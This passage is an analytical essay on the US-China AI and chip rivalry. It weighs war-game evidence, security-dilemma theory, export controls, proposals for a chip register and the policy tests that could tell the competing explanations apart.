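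Players who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players' views of that advantage were also related to how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. The formal models would predict this, because a larger gap between first and second place increases the reward for racing. But the runs do not show that the belief caused the advice. Players who already favoured confronting China might have been more inclined to believe in a decisive lead.

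RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game RAND designed to study when competitors might use preventive cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, and how their beliefs about the timing of AI affect the risks they take. RAND presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so it is too soon to treat Breakwater as evidence of how often rivals would attack.

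The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a game whose players represent governments and AI companies. A typical session has four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. It reports that companies usually sided with their own country's government. Espionage was widespread, and the theft of trained models or technical secrets was among the most common events. When the race split players into two national blocs, the losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI.

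In the war games, teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so no single player had a lead large enough to dominate. Fighting over Taiwan or other damage to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it. Running the games also led the organisers to believe that good outcomes depended on an agreement to respect the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race if such an agreement was in place. The formal models support much the same conclusion, that rivals are less dangerous when losing does not mean subjugation.

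### How much weight the exercises can bear

With only six runs, if four groups recommended sabotage, the share among all similar groups could plausibly be between about 20 and 95 per cent. More sessions would narrow that range but would not remove differences between players or moderators. A critique in War on the Rocks notes that war games commonly have few runs and many uncontrolled variables. A defence of such games in the same publication holds that their value lies partly in how and why players decide. On that view, the discussions in Two Moonshots are more useful than a count of the recommendations.

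The evidence from Intelligence Rising has a different weakness. It consists of the recollections of the three lead facilitators, whom an outside expert questioned systematically. They describe what happened "often" or "generally" after watching almost 200 hours of play, so their account deserves some attention. But the designers chose the game's events and rules partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

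A moderator's rulings in a war game can be mistaken for findings. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, who were former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The team's decision is evidence of what such people might do, but the higher risk of invasion came from the moderator's judgement about China, which an outsider would want to test.

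Americans and other Westerners are also poor substitutes for Chinese leaders. In Two Moonshots the Chinese programme was scripted, so the players could not discover how Beijing would respond to their advice. The exercise can show how an American government might react to alarming intelligence, but that is only one side of a spiral. Intelligence Rising did have players acting for China, but its organisers noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one US party to playing a president of the other. Thinking like a member of the Politburo would presumably be much harder for them, and the organisers' impression that China's leadership was more consistent may partly reflect how foreigners imagine it.

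Most of these games and models also assume that the race has a definite end. In the Abraham model exactly one country develops AGI, and in Two Moonshots the Chinese programme has a 12-month deadline. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, governments may never have to choose between striking and accepting defeat. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that follows leaders as they bring AGI into their economies and armed forces, which leaves more room for a slow contest.

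Frelinger and Mueller worry about the effects of winner-takes-all thinking. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about their strategy, Frelinger says that beliefs about AGI can produce self-induced fears and misunderstandings between governments. Telling officials in an exercise that a winner is about to emerge could reinforce those fears, even if the designers only wanted to test how people would cope.

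Researchers could test the link between belief and aggression by randomly assigning half the groups a briefing that says an AGI lead would last and the other half one that says it would fade. CSIS tried a broadly similar method in early 2023 with crisis games about military AI, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, and found that a country's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies players chose. Those games were not about a race to AGI, so they do not contradict the pattern in *Two Moonshots*. But they are a reason to run a controlled test before assuming that fear of a rival's AI will make officials more aggressive.

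## Whether the security dilemma explains the chip rivalry

Tighter chip controls will make Beijing build up faster if it mainly fears American power, but looser controls will help it expand at America's expense if that is what it wants. Many writers on the controls lean towards fear as Beijing's main motive and call the rivalry a security dilemma. But *The Security Dilemma Revisited* emphasises that the dilemma varies in strength across place and time, even though there is never a higher authority over states. Its strength in the chip rivalry depends on Jervis's two variables: whether observers can tell threatening measures from harmless ones, and whether attack or defence has the advantage.

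### Telling civilian from military use

The same accelerators can train a hospital's model for reading scans and an army's model for choosing targets. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, uses "dual-use distinguishability" to mean how easily a state can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, an aggressive state can pass off military work as civilian, and a peaceful state cannot prove that its work is harmless.

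Weapons often contain older chips than phones do. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, a 2025 law article by Bradford, Li and Waxman, notes that a new iPhone may use 3-nanometre chips, while America's latest stealth fighter still has systems with 90-nanometre chips designed about twenty years ago. A limit on the most advanced chips therefore mainly affects civilian buyers today, though armies may make more use of such chips later.

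Civilian and military uses become easier to tell apart as a system nears deployment. Chips and general-purpose models suit almost any task, whereas the software in an air-defence battery is plainly military. But by the time a rival sees that software, it is too late to withhold the chips that trained it, so export officials have to decide when they know least about the eventual use.

Kot points out that Taiwan's dominance of advanced chipmaking troubles Washington less than China's progress does, so the technology alone cannot explain American fears. Kot argues that American officials also judge how closely a country's civilian and military industries work together, and how much influence the state has over private companies. In China they see a national strategy of military-civil fusion, Communist Party organisations inside private firms, and "golden shares", which are small state holdings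 that can carry a veto or a board seat.

American rules used to distinguish between civilian and military buyers. Under a 1996 policy, American companies could sell China computers without a licence if they performed up to 7 billion operations a second and the buyer was civilian, but the limit for military buyers was 2 billion. In 2020, about 98 per cent of the $22.6 billion in dual-use exports to China that were subject to the controls still went without a licence.

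By then BIS was adding many more Chinese organisations to the Entity List. Kot sorted them by the reasons BIS gave and found that the number listed for supporting China's military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. These made up about two-thirds of all additions. In Kot's account, officials concluded that they could not keep up by listing companies one at a time, because a listed company could reappear under another name. That conclusion led to the country-wide chip rule of October 2022.

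The reasons BIS publishes may not be its actual reasons. Its main official reason for listing Huawei in 2019 was that the company had violated sanctions on Iran, but the trade talks with China also influenced the decision. Kot also raises the objection that hostility could explain both the controls and the suspicion of Chinese companies, and cannot rule it out. A government that already regards China as an enemy will restrict trade with it and tend to see every Chinese company as an arm of the state.

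The longer history supports this objection. Washington embargoed all trade with China from the Korean War until 1971, while the state ran the Chinese economy. In the 1980s the state still owned most large Chinese companies, but Washington sold China military technology because it wanted help against the Soviet Union. Companies' closeness to the army seems to affect how widely governments restrict trade only when those governments already distrust each other.

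Kot suggests testing the theory by comparing two periods that were equally hostile but differed in how easy it was to tell civilian from military uses, but doubts that such periods exist. Comparing companies at a single moment is easier. In spring 2025, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek were on none of the three American blacklists that Kot checked, but they still could not buy Nvidia's best chips. A company's own ties to the army no longer made much difference to whether it could buy them. The November 2026 rule on rented computing partly restored the older approach by exempting systems that only recommend products or content, so BIS evidently thinks it can recognise some harmless uses.

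Chinese officials have the same difficulty with American companies. Kot cites research finding that the United States mixes public and private institutions in defence innovation more thoroughly than China does. Chinese planners studied the American system closely when they designed military-civil fusion. They have good reason to assume that an American company's best model will be available to the Pentagon, though Kot does not test how much this frightens them.

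### What counting chips can show

Outsiders can count chips more easily than they can find out what the chips are doing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes giving every advanced AI chip a unique identity and recording each transfer in a register. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start. The register could ignore nearly all chips, since only about one in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip. Inspectors could later visit data centres and check racks at random. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which a chip busy with an undeclared job would fail to answer in time. The inspectors would learn whether the chip was busy, but not what it was computing.

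An accurate count of a country's chips limits what it can do with them in secret. Suppose a country has a million accelerators and a dangerous training run needs 100,000 of them for 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips, the remaining 50,000 would take 180 days to complete the run in secret. If they can account for 99 per cent, the remaining 10,000 would take 900 days. These figures assume that fewer chips can do the same work in proportionally more time. The count would therefore give inspectors more time to notice a secret run, even if they didn't know what any chip was for.

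Counting chips would do little to reassure a rival that fears a specialised weapon needing only a few hundred of them. It would do more for a rival that fears a decisive lead, because total computing power is one of the best available signs of who could build the most capable systems. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less useful if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread training over many distant sites.

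The register would also create a serious risk for the country under inspection, because saboteurs could use a list of where its best chips are to choose targets. China's internet regulator, already suspicious of American proposals for location tracking, would probably object to a foreign register on similar grounds.

Export controls also make counting chips harder in the long run. None of the six companies is Chinese, so the register would omit every accelerator that Huawei makes in China. Belfield recognised that controls encourage China to build its own supply chain, but in 2024 he thought self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. China is still far from self-sufficient, but Chinese developers already run many models on domestic chips. A register would cover more of China's computing power if Chinese companies were still buying from Nvidia.

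### Attack, defence and the four situations

Armies use AI for both attack and defence. At least 30 countries have air and missile defences that can operate autonomously, according to figures Kot cites. Loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, are more useful for attack. The Pentagon wants to connect the sensors of all its services and have AI identify targets and recommend weapons, which would help with both attack and defence. In a war over Taiwan, better targeting could help China destroy aircraft on runways, and it could also help Taiwan sink landing ships.

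The main disagreement is about the most advanced AI systems, which Hendrycks and Khoja think could undermine nuclear deterrence and Fearon thinks could not. If Fearon is right, defence keeps the advantage where a great power's survival is at stake, even if AI helps attackers in cyberspace or at the start of a regional war. Jervis's test is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on offence, and nobody has a reliable figure for AI.

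The chip rivalry best fits the situation that Jervis thought the most common of his four, in which offensive and defensive measures look alike but defence has the advantage. The evidence that they look alike is strong, at least for chips and general-purpose models. The judgement that defence has the advantage is much less certain. It rests largely on nuclear weapons, and it would be wrong if AI made a disarming first strike possible.

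The dilemma in that situation is fairly mild, but governments may still behave as if attack had the advantage, as European leaders did before 1914. If officials in Washington and Beijing believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all others, they will have reason to act early even if Fearon is right.

### Harm on purpose

In the classic security dilemma, a state threatens others as a by-product of strengthening itself. Britain built a navy to protect its food supply, and that navy also threatened Germany. An export control, by contrast, makes the United States safer only by making China weaker than it would otherwise be. American officials openly sought the largest possible lead and a weaker Chinese chip industry, so Chinese officials who see the controls as directed against their country are right.

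Kot tries to adapt the theory by asking whether a state can tell a protective economic measure from a predatory one. A chip ban can be both, because it keeps American technology out of Chinese weapons and also holds back Chinese industry. Even subsidies are ambiguous, since China's new factories for older chips might be meant to supply its own carmakers or to drive foreign chipmakers out of business. This uncertainty is real, but it does not fully answer the objection, because China could understand American motives perfectly and still lose the chips.

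The security dilemma still helps to explain how the two governments misread each other's motives. A government may deliberately harm a rival out of fear, and the rival may mistake that fear for a wish to dominate. Janet Yellen, then the US treasury secretary, said in 2023 that the US export controls were not designed to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. She may have meant it, but the controls had just denied the same chips to weapons laboratories and to Chinese companies with no military customers. The 2025 rule on subsidiaries caused a similar misunderstanding.

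The theory also helps explain cases where a government means to do some harm but does much more, or harms the wrong people. The stoppages at Honda's factories in 2025 are one example. Another is the controls on AI chips, which grew well beyond identifiable military users because officials could not separate those users from everyone else.

Better information, however, would help less here than in the classic security dilemma. Two states that armed only out of mutual fear could relax once they understood each other, but Chinese leaders who fully understood American policy would learn that Washington wants to keep them well behind in a technology they consider vital. The theory therefore fits the two countries' build-ups better than it fits American efforts to deny China the technology. American data centres and Chinese chip subsidies make the other side less safe mainly as a by-product, much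 as the British navy did.

### Conflicting aims, bottlenecks and domestic politics

The rivalry may be dangerous because the two governments want incompatible things, above all over Taiwan, where their dispute does not depend on a misunderstanding. In one version of this argument, which Kot takes from the political scientists Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim, a rising power must innovate to keep growing, and the dominant power cuts off its rival's access to technology to stay ahead. If the argument is right, the deterrence model applies and concessions will mostly help a determined competitor.

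Kot prefers the security dilemma, partly because the alternative is fatalistic and offers little guidance to anyone who wants to reduce tension, but neither objection shows that the alternative is false. The restraint of both governments at Busan, and of China after the American rule of November 2026, is better evidence against the alternative, although governments with incompatible aims can also choose to postpone an expensive fight. The dispute over Taiwan is stronger evidence of a real conflict than anything in the chip trade.

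Another explanation is what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponised interdependence. Much of the world economy runs through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch its rivals or cut them off. On this account, Washington restricts chips and Beijing restricts minerals largely because each controls a bottleneck in the supply of something the other needs.

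This explains some moves that fear of AI cannot, such as Washington's restrictions on ethane, its exchange of H20 licences for magnets, and China's export controls on Japan.

But American companies already dominated chip design in 2015, years before BIS began adding Chinese organisations to the Entity List in large numbers. Washington could also use its chip rules far more harshly against South Korea or the Netherlands than it does. A bottleneck therefore does much more to explain which weapon a government chooses than why it wants to hurt a particular country. The two governments will have fewer such weapons if their industries continue to separate, and Kot expects them to concentrate more on building up those industries.

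Domestic politics also affects which policy tools governments choose. Bradford and colleagues point out that Congress has given presidents broad power over exports, so they can impose controls quickly and keep them for years. Subsidies need money from Congress and conflict with many lawmakers' belief in free markets. China's government can direct its companies far more freely, but its system has fewer ways to correct a mistaken plan. In Europe, national governments have kept most powers over security, so Washington needed to persuade only the Netherlands, not the whole European Union, to restrict sales of ASML's machines.

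Bradford and colleagues expect domestic pressures to slow escalation. American chipmakers lobby to keep selling to China, and their lobbying can benefit Beijing. China's leaders need economic growth and have tended to choose retaliation that does little harm at home, such as an antitrust investigation of Nvidia. Writing in early 2025, Bradford and colleagues expected neither a truce nor an uncontrolled spiral. China's worldwide rare-earth rules that October were a much larger threat than the retaliation they had described, and a truce followed three weeks later. Both sides' quick retreat fits their argument better than the rules do, although fear of further shortages could have caused it without any lobbying.

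The domestic politics explanation is most convincing for sudden reversals. Between April and December 2025, Washington went from stopping H20 sales to approving sales of the much more powerful H200. China had hardly become less threatening, but Nvidia had lobbied heavily and the president wanted a trade deal.

Companies may not keep restraining the rivalry. As Nvidia loses Chinese customers, it has fewer sales to defend while its Chinese competitors have more to protect, so political pressure can shift towards further separation. Domestic politics also does not explain why both American parties came to see China as the main rival, and Bradford and colleagues present their account as a supplement to explanations based on power and threats.

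The security dilemma explains the breadth of the controls and some of the escalation better than it explains why the controls exist. Washington would have had reasons to oppose a stronger Chinese army even if it had understood Beijing's intentions perfectly. But because it couldn't separate that army's chips from everyone else's, a limited policy came to affect most of China's AI industry.

### What governments should do, and how to tell who is right

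If fear is the main problem, Washington should narrow its controls and say where they will stop. For example, it could return to the sliding scale it abandoned in 2022, so that Chinese planners would know roughly how far behind the United States intends to keep them.

Checks on chips could make a narrower policy safer for Washington. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that accepted international safeguards on AI could import advanced chips. Belfield presents this as a way to ease restrictions once inspectors can verify a country's assurances, but thinks an inspection agency without China is more likely, given the general hostility, Chinese anger at the controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency limited to America's allies could help catch smugglers but would do little to reassure Beijing. For that, Chinese inspectors would probably need some access to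 American data centres as well.

Such arrangements take time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, did not have its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. The Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory delayed arms control for years. An agreement on AI could still begin with a smaller step, such as exchanging counts of the chips in the largest data centres.

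If the two countries' aims really conflict, firmer controls make more sense, especially if allies adopt them too, and Washington should give up a control only in return for something lasting. Stating limits on the controls would still be useful, because China has no reason to show restraint if they tighten whatever it does.

A government worried mainly about bottlenecks should find second suppliers before it starts a confrontation. If domestic politics is the problem, better procedures could help, such as a White House requirement that senior officials approve any new rule likely to affect China during a truce. That might have delayed the September 2025 rule on subsidiaries, or at least shown Beijing that the president had chosen it.

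A dependable American offer would help to distinguish between the explanations. The H20 and H200 licences could not do this because Washington could withdraw them at any time. For example, Congress could guarantee Chinese companies a supply of chips two generations old for ten years, and both countries could accept the same checks on their largest data centres. The two governments' positions on Taiwan would not change.

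| If the rivalry comes mainly from | Beijing's likely response to the offer |
|---|---|
| Fear and misjudged motives | Buy the chips and accept lasting limits on its mineral controls |
| Conflicting aims | Buy the chips, press for better ones and keep the mineral controls for a later confrontation |
| Possession of bottlenecks | Keep using the mineral controls until other countries can refine enough themselves |
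| Domestic politics and industry | Welcome or restrict the chips according to whether AI developers or chipmakers have more influence |

The most revealing evidence would be whether China kept its export restrictions on gallium and magnets. These restrictions do not improve Chinese chips, and their main use in this rivalry is to put pressure on other countries. If Beijing gave them up in return for a chip supply it could trust, fear would look like the main cause. If it kept them, the next thing to watch would be whether it looked for new ways to apply pressure once other countries could refine their own minerals, as a government with conflicting aims would. Continued spending on its own chip industry would prove little, because even a reassured government would want protection in case a future US Congress reversed course.
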